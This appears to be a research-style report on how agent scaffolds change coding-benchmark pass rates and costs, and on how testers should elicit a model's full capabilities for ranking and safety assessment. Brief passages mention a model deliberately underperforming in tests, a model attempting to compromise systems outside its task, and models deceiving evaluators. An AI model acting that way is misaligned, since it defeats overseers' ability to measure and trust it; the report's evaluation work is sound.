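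*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's native scaffolds with deepagents, a scaffold that works with any company's models but is not a minimal loop. It used private tasks to reduce the chance that the models remembered the answers. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in each scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its native scaffold than in deepagents, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in its native scaffold, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. Neither result shows an average advantage for either scaffold, but the intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equivalent.

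For Opus, the small average concealed two opposite differences:

| Tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 | Native scaffold (%) | deepagents (%) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 repository tasks | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| 19 contest problems | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |

A test of whether the two kinds of task differ gives a *p*-value of 0.003. But Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results, and presents the pattern as a hypothesis to test in a new study. GPT-5.5 showed no such reversal. It solved every contest problem in both scaffolds, so no difference could appear there, and it scored 1.6 points higher on repository tasks in its native scaffold.

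The 80 tasks were also not a random sample, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which the two native set-ups had disagreed in an earlier round. The 20-minute time limit may also have affected the comparison. Opus ran out of time in 32 of 160 runs in deepagents but in only one run in Anthropic's scaffold. In 11 of the 32, it had already written a passing patch.

Two other studies also found small differences in pass rates but can't exclude sizeable effects. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts at each. Changing the scaffold moved pass rates by only a few points, as Dickson reports. But with a 13% flip rate, 30 tasks with three attempts each could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more for one model on one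 benchmark, even if repeating attempts reduced noise as much as adding tasks.

The 50-task study by Vats and Golev, which ran each set-up once, has a similar limitation. Its largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. OpenCode and OpenHands had identical pass rates with both models, but 50 tasks were too few to rule out a difference of several points.

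### Where the cost differences come from

Scaffolds that perform similarly can still differ greatly in cost. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The cost depends on the preamble, the conversation history and the number of steps.

The preamble is the fixed text, mainly the system prompt and tool definitions, that the scaffold sends with every call to the model. It was about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-swe-agent. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives 12,800 tokens for a later release of Claude Code, counted with a different tokenizer. The definitions of 18 tools made up more than two-thirds of this. The same paper gives 11,400 tokens for Codex and 240 for a scaffold with only a shell.

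Liu and Han's three scaffolds all resend a history containing tool results of about the same length, but Claude Code's history also seems to include the model's own reasoning. Liu and Han inferred this because they could match the measured token counts only by including the reasoning.

The first runs with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks show how these parts combine:

| GLM-5.3-Flash, average per task | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
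|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Input tokens per step | 75,000 | 46,000 | 35,000 |
| Total input tokens | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Cost (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Tasks passed, of 45 | 22 | 20 | 18 |

Claude Code and mini-swe-agent took similar numbers of steps, so they differed mainly in the input per step. The longer preamble accounts for slightly more than half of the extra 29,000 tokens. OpenCode was cheapest mostly because it stopped sooner. It also passed the fewest tasks, but a difference of four is too small to show that stopping early lowered the score.

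With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent used the most tokens despite its tiny preamble. If a run has *T* steps, a preamble of *P* tokens and a history that grows by *g* tokens per step, the total input is roughly

*T* × *P* + *g* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2.

Claude Code took 104 steps and its history grew by about 1,300 tokens per step, which gives 1.7 million tokens for the preamble and 7.0 million for the history. Mini-swe-agent added less history per step, about 1,040 tokens, but took 141 steps, which gives 0.1 million tokens for the preamble and 10.2 million for the history. Its extra steps added more tokens than its shorter preamble saved.

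Its cost was only about 4% higher than Claude Code's, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed, and nearly all the input in these runs qualified. DeepSeek charged about 3% of the normal price for such input, and the provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charged about 29%. Recalculating each model's costs with the other provider's prices did not change the order of the scaffolds.

A difference in token use can become a difference in pass rate if a tester limits the number of tokens. Liu and Han took the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, in which all three scaffolds had scored about 83%, and counted any attempt that had produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-swe-agent's to 33.7%. An agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently, but a tester who sets a tight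 limit could mistake a scaffold that uses more tokens for a less capable one.

Other studies also found that cost varies more than pass rate, though not for every model. Pan and colleagues measured cost differences of up to fivefold. In the scaffold test by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold, but Kimi K3 used 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, so the minimal scaffold is not always the cheapest.

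The most extreme figure is probably a counting error. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total works out to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. A scaffold that resends its prompt and history on every turn is very unlikely to use so few, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of the resent text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how scaffolds count tokens may explain part of the gap.

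Arjmandi found a similar error after publishing the first version of *Harness or Model?*. Some software includes reused input in its token totals and some reports it separately, and the study's program had counted it twice for deepagents. In the first version, each solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in the native scaffold for Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure is still uncertain because token use was not recorded for 58 runs on the Anthropic account.

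A scaffold can also come to use more tokens without getting better. Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan (2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, according to a summary by the software vendor Future AGI. Liu and Han report that the study found no significant improvement in score. A blog post about the study, *Don't Blame the Model* (2026), reports that token use rose 70%, from 391,000 to 668,000 per task. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a small improvement from one release to the next, but a large and steady improvement over 35 releases would have been much easier to detect.

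## Whether stronger models lose less in a minimal scaffold

Liu and Han found an average difference close to zero between Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, but some models could still have done better with one scaffold and some with the other. A common guess is that weak models need an elaborate scaffold but strong ones can manage with a shell. If so, among models tested on the same date, the stronger ones should have smaller gaps between the two scaffolds.

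The strongest models at any time have probably had the most agentic training, but they have also had more general training and often have more parameters. A comparison across models can therefore show that stronger ones lose less in a minimal scaffold without showing whether agentic training is the cause.

### Ramp's comparison of 13 models

In autumn 2026, Ramp, a company that sells business software, ran models on a benchmark called SWE-Bench v2, both in their native scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only a shell. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results with each model's score on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index. These are the three models that lost the most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost the least:

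| Model | Index | Native scaffold (%) | Shell only (%) | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | 9.8 | 1.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | 9.8 | 1.55 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 9.0 | 1.46 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 0.8 | 1.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | −3.4 | 0.85 |

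Among 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304, *p* = 0.051).

The blog post does not give the number of tasks, but every score in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 runs per model and scaffold. If there were 500 tasks and the flip rate were the 13% that Liu and Han measured, each gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The three large losses would then be far too big to be chance, while Opus 5.5's gain would be only about two standard errors from zero. A higher flip rate would weaken the evidence for both the losses and the gain, but even at 25% the large losses would be at least four standard errors from zero.

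The trend is less certain. Several of the models come from the same developers, so they are not 13 independent cases. The two models with the highest index in the table are both Anthropic's, and something specific to Anthropic's training could produce much of the slope. The index may also overlap with what Ramp measured. The index includes DeepSWE, whose published results all use mini-swe-agent. If Artificial Analysis runs DeepSWE the same way, a model that works badly with only a shell gets a lower index, and that alone would produce some of the correlation.

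The losses of Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra are also hard to explain by strength. Their indices are 41 and 42, but their losses differ by 9 points, about four standard errors under the assumptions above. GPT-6.1 Terra's index is twice GPT-6 Luna's, yet both models lost the same number of points.

### Strength or familiar tools?

OpenAI's models may lose more because a minimal scaffold lacks a particular tool. Codex's `apply_patch` tool takes changes written in OpenAI's own patch format. A model that learned to edit mainly with this tool has to use a less practised method when it has only a shell. Epoch AI has separate logic for supplying tools to OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1, with guards against overriding Codex's native tools. This suggests that testers have had to accommodate reliance on particular tools, though it doesn't show how much that reliance affects scores.

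In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety compared scaffolds by running three GPT-5.4 models in both Codex and Terminus 2, which has no editing tool. For two Claude models, it compared its own Terminus 2 results with the scores Anthropic had reported.

| Model | Terminus 2 (%) | Codex, or Anthropic's reported score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 |
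| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | 53.4 | −3.3 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same in Terminus 2, but only GPT-5.4 did clearly better in the other set-up. This fits the tool-based explanation. The evidence from the Claude models is weaker because Anthropic's scores come from a different tester and may reflect different time limits or machines.

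Familiarity with tools is a weaker explanation for the differences among the GPT-5.4 models, because OpenAI presumably trained all three with similar tools. The two smaller models still lost about three times as much as the largest. All three scored within 4 points of one another in Codex, but they were 13 points apart in Terminus 2. The smaller models may have had narrower training, or they may be worse at finding a substitute for a missing tool. CAIS also found a gap of about 25 points for the older GPT-5.

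Other OpenAI models have done well outside Codex. In Arjmandi's test, GPT-5.5 showed no clear loss in deepagents. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra did slightly better in Pi than in Codex on all three benchmarks. These results suggest that a strong OpenAI model can do without Codex's editing tool, but not that it needs only a shell, because Pi has its own editing tool.

Strength and familiarity could both matter. A model would then lose heavily only if it can't adapt to a scaffold that lacks the tools it learned to use. This would explain why GPT-5.4 lost less than its smaller versions. It would also explain why Muse Wonder lost little despite its modest index, if its developer had trained it to work in a shell. A simple test would be to add `apply_patch` alone to Ramp's generic scaffold. If GPT-6.1 Terra recovered most of the 9.8 points it lost, the missing tool would explain most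 of the loss.

### Removing tools and plans from one scaffold

Fan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of tools, because they kept the rest of the scaffold the same. In one condition, the model had a shell and tools to read, write, edit and search files. In the other, it had the shell but not the file and search tools. Both conditions kept a planning tool and context compaction, so the shell-only version was not fully minimal. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, with these results:

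| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools (%) | Shell only (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools (%) | Shell only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Within the Nemotron family, the loss from a minimal scaffold shrank as models got larger on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and became a gain for the largest model. On SWE-bench Verified, that gain was statistically significant, and the cost fell by about half. The model made 32% fewer tool calls with only a shell, apparently because it combined several operations in one command. On Terminal-Bench it solved only five more of the 89 tasks, but the cost still fell by 30%.

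The smallest model mostly failed by calling tools it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Its low score therefore reflects tool calls it learned in training as well as its limited ability.

The Mistral model is a clear exception to the pattern with size. With all tools, it scored slightly higher than the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified, but it lost 23 points with only the shell. A third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with all tools. On Terminal-Bench, it gained almost 7 points, or six tasks, with only the shell. When it had all tools, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench Verified. The model could evidently use a shell, but it relied on other tools for bug fixing.

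Planning also helped the weakest model most. A persistent written plan raised the 30B model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%, and the share of its runs that ended before any edit fell from 69% to 28%. For the 550B and Mistral models, the plan lowered the score by 2.0 and 0.4 points, respectively, and cut the cost by about 30%, mostly by preventing repeated checks after the fix.

Context handling showed the opposite pattern within the Nemotron family. With the largest context window tested (128,000 tokens), Fan and colleagues' four methods for shortening the history raised the 550B model's score by an average of 6 points on each benchmark. The 30B model gained almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified and 2 points on Terminal-Bench. The larger model worked longer on bug fixes, with a median of more than 70 turns compared with about 40, so it had more history to manage. A stronger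 model may need less help with actions and planning but more help managing its history on long runs.

### Tests of the prediction on other tasks

Starace preregistered a prediction that leading models would have smaller scaffold gaps than mid-tier ones in the GAIA experiment. A model's gap is the difference between its best and worst scores in three scaffolds. On the easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5, roughly as predicted.

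Results on the harder questions did not match the prediction. The gaps were 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini, 14 for Opus, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures count runs crashed by a software fault as failures, and the fault mainly affected the structured scaffolds with Anthropic's models. Excluding those runs raises Sonnet's gap to 22 points and Opus's to 28, so the strongest Anthropic model depended most on the scaffold. On the easier questions, excluding them reduces Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

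The scaffold's effect differed between models by a statistically significant amount, whichever way Starace counted the faulty runs. This is better evidence that the effect depends on the model than that it depends on the model's strength, since the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. Starace had planned to let the models reason privately but ran them all without it to limit costs. The planning stages may therefore have partly replaced that reasoning, as the richer scaffolds seemed to do for a Qwen model in Liu and Han's test.

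*Finding the Right Fit* reports even larger interactions. It tested five models in four scaffolds: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek Harness and an agent built with the framework openJiuwen. It also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The table shows the percentages of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each agent passed:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | openJiuwen | Pi | Native |
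|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 41.3 | 30.2 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 60.3 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 41.3 | 31.7 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 28.6 | 11.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | – |

Claude scored 8 points above GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30 points below it in Pi. Most differences of a few points here could be chance, because 5 points is only three tasks, but Claude's drop from 36 passes in OpenHands to 19 in Pi is much too large to be chance.

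In Pi, the leanest of these scaffolds, Claude scored 19 points lower than in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra scored 5 points higher than in Codex. This reverses the pattern in the Ramp and CAIS results, where OpenAI's models lost the most and Anthropic's lost little or nothing. Those results came from different models, but the contrast makes it hard to say that one company's models generally need their native scaffold.

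Small details of how a scaffold handles errors may explain some of these results. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and 34 Pi runs across two of the three benchmarks hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra avoided this by setting its own limit on most commands. OpenHands ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failed action. In 48 of those runs, Kimi K3 repeatedly called the edit tool without supplying the new text. A minimal scaffold could easily include a time limit and a clearer error message.

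Kimi scored 5.6 to 11.1 points higher in openJiuwen than in its next-best scaffold on all three benchmarks. The best scaffold for each of the other models changed from one benchmark to another. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* reports a similar result for value for money. Runta ran five models in 22 scaffolds on 62 tasks, four times each, and a different scaffold gave the best value with each model. With so many scaffolds, chance alone could make several different ones come out best.

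### The spread across models and across scaffolds

Even when models and scaffolds interact strongly, the choice of model may matter more on average than the choice of scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* ran the same five models in the same four scaffolds, so the two effects can be compared directly. The table averages each model's scores over the scaffolds and each scaffold's scores over the models, then gives the difference between the highest and lowest averages. ALE-CLI is a set of command-line tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and TUA-Bench tests general use of a terminal.

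| Benchmark | Spread across models (points) | Spread across scaffolds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| ALE-CLI | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 47.2 | 6.7 |

The spread across scaffolds was similar on all three benchmarks, while the spread across models depended heavily on the tasks. The spread across models also depends on which ones a tester includes, because one weak model can make the choice of model look more important. Averaging over models hides large scaffold effects on individual models, such as Claude's 27-point range on Terminal-Bench 4. An earlier analysis of Agents' Last Exam, cited in the same paper, also found a larger spread across models than across scaffolds, and found that a lean scaffold kept its accuracy at lower cost.

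*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen et al., 2026) gave agents 200 web applications and asked them to find and fix bugs in a named feature without telling them what was wrong. Pass rates ranged from 28.0% to 59.0% across 15 model-scaffold pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate across five scaffolds ranged from 35.0% in Claude Code and Muse Code to 42.5% in Codex.

The range across the 15 agents is wider partly because the group is larger. The standard deviations, which allow a fairer comparison, are 9.0 points across the 15 agents and 3.3 across the five scaffolds. The 9.0 points include some effects of scaffolds and reasoning settings, which also varied among the agents.

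Luna did best in its native scaffold, but with five scaffolds that would happen by chance one time in five. None of the five was minimal, so the results don't show how Luna would do with only a shell. A short prompt instruction to test each application in a browser raised GLM-5.3's pass rate by 12 points, more than the gap between Luna's best and worst scaffolds.

### A study that could separate strength from training

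The comparisons so far mostly involve finished models that differ in size, general training, agentic training and familiarity with particular tools. Separating the effects of strength and training would take a before-and-after comparison of one base model, as Tian and colleagues made, but with a truly minimal scaffold, new tasks, and the same token and time limits throughout. The main result would be the change in the gap:

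*D* = *G*(before) − *G*(after).

A positive *D* means the gap shrank. Because the overall pass rate would probably rise, the study should also compare odds ratios.

Agentic training could shrink the gap simply by making the model better at programming. To check this, the study needs another version of the model with a similar amount of further training on code and written solutions, but without acting in an environment. If the gap shrank equally in both trained versions, the more likely explanation would be general ability, but if it shrank only after agentic training, it would be practice at acting.

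A second minimal scaffold with an unfamiliar command format would help detect scaffold overfitting. Researchers could also train one version of a model with a special editing tool and another with only a shell, then test each with and without the tool. If familiarity explains the large losses, each version should do best with the tools it was trained with.

The study would need to run each set-up several times. *D* combines the noise from two gaps, so the smallest change the study could reliably detect is √2 times as large as for a single gap. With a flip rate of 13%, 500 tasks and one run of each set-up, that is 6.4 points, larger than many of the gaps measured in autumn 2026. Four runs of each set-up would reduce it to about 3.2 points if most of the flips come from variation between reruns. For the two main versions in two scaffolds, that would take 8,000 task attempts.

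Repeating the experiment with a smaller and a larger base model would also test the effect of model strength. Both models would get the same training, tools and tasks, so differences in how their developers had trained them could not explain a smaller gap for the larger model.

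## What this means for testing new models

Which scaffold a tester should use for a new model depends on whether the score is meant to rank models, track progress over several years, or estimate the most a model could do if someone misused it or left it to act alone. A scaffold that works well for ranking can badly understate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

### Ranking models

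Models can only be ranked fairly if they are all tested with the same scaffold, tasks and limits. A minimal scaffold is a good default because it leaves more of the work to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of help. At the most automated level, where the scaffold carries out every critical step and the models fill in templates, the models tie. Differences appear when the models have to do everything, including handling faults and submitting the final records.

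The weakest models can fail by making a bad decision after a fault, or by deciding correctly and then miscopying the records. A middle level of scaffolding, where the scaffold copies the records and the model only decides whether to retry or skip, helps to tell these failures apart.

A minimal scaffold can still favor some models over others. The order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reversed between OpenHands and Pi, so a tester who used only one of those scaffolds could have wrongly concluded that one model was better in general. Running the top few models in a second scaffold shows whether their order holds. If it doesn't, the tester should report both orders.

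### Following progress

Using the same minimal scaffold to track models over several years can exaggerate progress. GPT-4 Turbo passed 11% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks with only a shell and 18% in SWE-agent. Suppose a new model passes 80% of the same tasks in either scaffold. The improvement is then 69 percentage points if we compare shell-only scores, but 62 if we compare each model's best score.

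The exaggeration is larger when measured in odds. The new model's odds of passing are 4, which is 32 times GPT-4 Turbo's odds in the shell but only 18 times its odds in SWE-agent. At the slope from METR's data for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's odds in the shell and in SWE-agent corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. If the same slope applied to older models, a trend based on shell-only runs would start at about half the right level and show about one extra doubling, because it would count learning to work without an editor as growth in ability.

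Testing a new model with an old, elaborate scaffold can understate its ability. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1, so a tester who used only that scaffold would have missed a large improvement.

A tester can avoid both errors by publishing two series, one using a fixed minimal scaffold and the other giving the best result anyone has found for each model with a stated budget. The second series requires rerunning old models while they are still available, because a scaffold written in 2026 might also help a model from 2024.

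### Estimating the most a model could do

Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the scaffold, so the relevant score is the best one that person could plausibly get. Safety thresholds often refer to a model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, given "the right tools and access". If Astra had failed in a bare loop, that would have been weak evidence that it was below that level.

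A small average gap between scaffolds doesn't settle this question, because an attacker uses one model and can pick whichever scaffold suits it. Claude Code's average lead over mini-swe-agent in Liu and Han's study was 0.2 points, but the gap for a single model can be much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The generalist scaffold may have been poor, as it seems to have been on CORE-Bench, but a tester who had only the lower scores would still have greatly underestimated both models.

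The scaffold can also change how a model tends to behave. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a preliminary result from OpenAI on how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task. The measured rate could be more than 100 times lower with the production scaffold and system prompt than with the company's research set-up. The production figure is the relevant one for ordinary customers, but the research figure is closer to what a cautious tester needs for a model running inside the company with fewer restrictions.

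### The bias from picking the best scaffold

Testing several scaffolds and reporting the best score introduces a bias. Suppose a model has the same true pass rate in three scaffolds, and each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected maximum of three independent draws from a normal distribution is

3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85

standard deviations above the mean. The best of the three scores will therefore overstate the true pass rate by about 1.7 points on average. With seven equal scaffolds the bias is 2.7 points, and with 12 it is 3.3.

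Rerunning the winning scaffold removes this bias if the tester reports only the new score. Averaging the two scores would keep half the bias. If someone has tuned the scaffold to the test tasks, rerunning it on those tasks doesn't correct for the tuning, so the tester needs new tasks.

If the scaffolds really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let the true pass rates have a standard deviation of τ across scaffolds and the run-to-run error a standard deviation of σ, both roughly normal. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the mean is

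τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With σ at 2 points, the share is 20% if τ is 1 point and 90% if τ is 6. Trying several scaffolds therefore mostly selects for lucky results when they all work about equally well, but it is very useful when some of them suit the model badly.

The 1.7-point upward bias is a poor safety margin, even if an estimate of the most a model could do should perhaps err on the high side. It is far smaller than many real elicitation gains, and its size depends on how many scaffolds the tester happened to try. It also distorts comparisons, because a new model tested in three scaffolds would appear better than an equally good older model tested in one.

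### A testing procedure

These steps would find most of the problems described so far at moderate cost. The tester should first choose a development set for debugging and a separate test set for final scores.

1. **Run the model in a minimal scaffold.** Faults in the connection or the test environment are easier to find here than in a product with compaction and subagents. This run also gives the baseline score.
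2. **Run it in its native scaffold.** Keep the tasks, reasoning level and token and time limits the same. A much higher score suggests that the model relies on tools or memory features from its training. A much lower one may mean that the product expects a user to be present.
3. **Rerun both set-ups without changing anything.** The reruns show how many outcomes change by chance. With 500 tasks, two runs per scaffold and a 13% flip rate, the comparison can reliably detect a difference of about 3 points, if most flips come from variation between reruns.
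4. **Read a random sample of failed trajectories.** If a set-up fault caused a tenth of the failures, a sample of 30 would include at least one such case about 96% of the time. Faults of this kind include patches the grader can't apply, calls to missing tools and responses that stop at a length limit.
5. **Raise the token budget.** If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the first result is too low.
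6. **Stop according to a rule written in advance.** The rule might end the work after two successive changes have each added less than 2 points on fresh development tasks, or when a fixed number of working days has passed.

The fifth step needs a control. Retrying only the failed tasks with a larger budget takes fewer runs than retrying every task, but some would pass on a second attempt even with the old budget, as Liu and Han found with OpenCode. The tester should therefore also rerun the failed tasks with the old budget and credit the larger budget only with the difference in passes.

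The stopping rule matters because the people who test a model often have an interest in the result. A developer who hopes to stay below a safety threshold can stop improving the scaffold early, and one who wants a high score for an announcement can keep going. The rule should also account for how far the model's score is from the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and a model passes 10% of the tasks, the gains in most of the studies above wouldn't be enough to reach it. If the model passes 50%, they often would be, and the tester should keep improving the scaffold or treat the threshold as reached.

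METR already uses a similar procedure. It chooses the scaffold on development tasks and measures the score on others, which also avoids the selection bias. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

These steps can rule out particular reasons for a low score, such as a missing tool or an exhausted budget, but they can't show that a model lacks an ability. A model that deliberately performs badly in tests could still fail in every scaffold, and reading its trajectories might not reveal why.

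### More attempts and larger budgets

An attacker may also be able to spend more than the tester did. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes an 88% chance of at least one success over 20 attempts. This helps an attacker who can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a break-in but much harder for, say, a plan for a laboratory experiment.

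A model tends to pass or fail the same tasks repeatedly, so its attempts are not independent. METR found that on tasks taking a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating attempts would mainly help with the mixed third. A tester who applied the formula for independent attempts to the average success rate would predict far too much improvement.

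Larger budgets have had mixed results. Parallel attempts helped Claude Sonnet 4, and a larger budget per task closed the gap that Buchanan and colleagues had found between Codex and Terminus 2. But Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from extra tokens in METR's test of Claude Code. A larger budget seems to matter most when the original limit was cutting off useful work, which a plot of score against tokens can show.

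### If the headroom lies in training

Outside testers usually can't fine-tune a closed model. They can improve its scaffold until nothing more helps and still learn little about what the developer's next round of training will add. As training takes over work that scaffolds used to do, the share of a model's possible improvement that these testers can't measure grows.

How much this matters depends on who might use the model. An ordinary customer can change the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, so testers can get a reasonable idea of what that customer could achieve by working on the scaffold. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can also train the model further. The developer can train it with far more data and computation, and may already be doing so while outsiders test the current version.

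In the training studies by Peng, Tian, Ye and their colleagues, training alone raised a model's score on some tasks by more than a better scaffold had. The studies used small open models, and the gains may not carry over to a leading model that has already had extensive agentic training.

A failed fine-tuning attempt is also weak evidence that no headroom exists. In Ye and colleagues' chemistry experiment, one training method lowered the model's score and another more than doubled it. A tester who had tried only the first method would have wrongly concluded that there was no headroom.

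Safety researchers have debated in online forums how large the "post-training overhang" is, meaning the ability that a fairly small amount of further training could bring out of a model. One side thinks reinforcement learning has already brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach, at least on the kinds of tasks used in training. They point out that METR's own elicitation work gained less than waiting about six months for developers to improve their training. For messier tasks, they suggest cautiously assuming that a model could do as well as it does on the tasks it trained on.

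Not everyone on this side thinks the overhang is negligible. One participant saw the rise of reasoning models as evidence of an earlier overhang, and was unsure how much remained.

Their critics answer that developers have put far more effort into programming than into tasks such as running a small business or operating a graphical browser, so failures on those tasks may reflect a lack of training and suitable tools. Trusting a low score also means believing that today's testers are better at elicitation than all the engineers who will work with the model over the next few years. Another objection is that current methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced models, perhaps gradually, so a growing gap might look like a series of ordinary mistakes.

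The disagreement is mainly about whether dangerous tasks are similar enough to the tasks used in training. The first side has the better case for bug fixing, where developers have trained models heavily and scaffolds now add little. For long projects with no automatic test of success, that side's cautious estimate depends on matching very different kinds of tasks by difficulty, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The large effect of memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a leading model can still be capable of much more on unfamiliar tasks than its score indicates.

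Developers could reduce the uncertainty by testing successive versions from one training run in a fixed scaffold and giving outside testers the results. If the score were still rising steeply at the end of the run, another round of training would probably raise it further. Testers could also work inside the company. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. Extending such access to supervised fine-tuning would address the problem more directly than another scaffold.

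### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed official rules on elicitation. It is voluntary, and companies may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

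The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in an online edition, sets requirements for the most advanced models. It defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects so that a test can measure the full range likely to be attainable. Companies that sign must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. Examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and changes to scaffolding, tools and the amount of computation.

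Two minimum requirements affect the choice of scaffold. The company's elicitation must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and it must match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". If the company sells the model inside an elaborate product, a score from a minimal scaffold alone would be hard to defend under the second requirement, unless the company could show that the product adds nothing on the relevant tasks.

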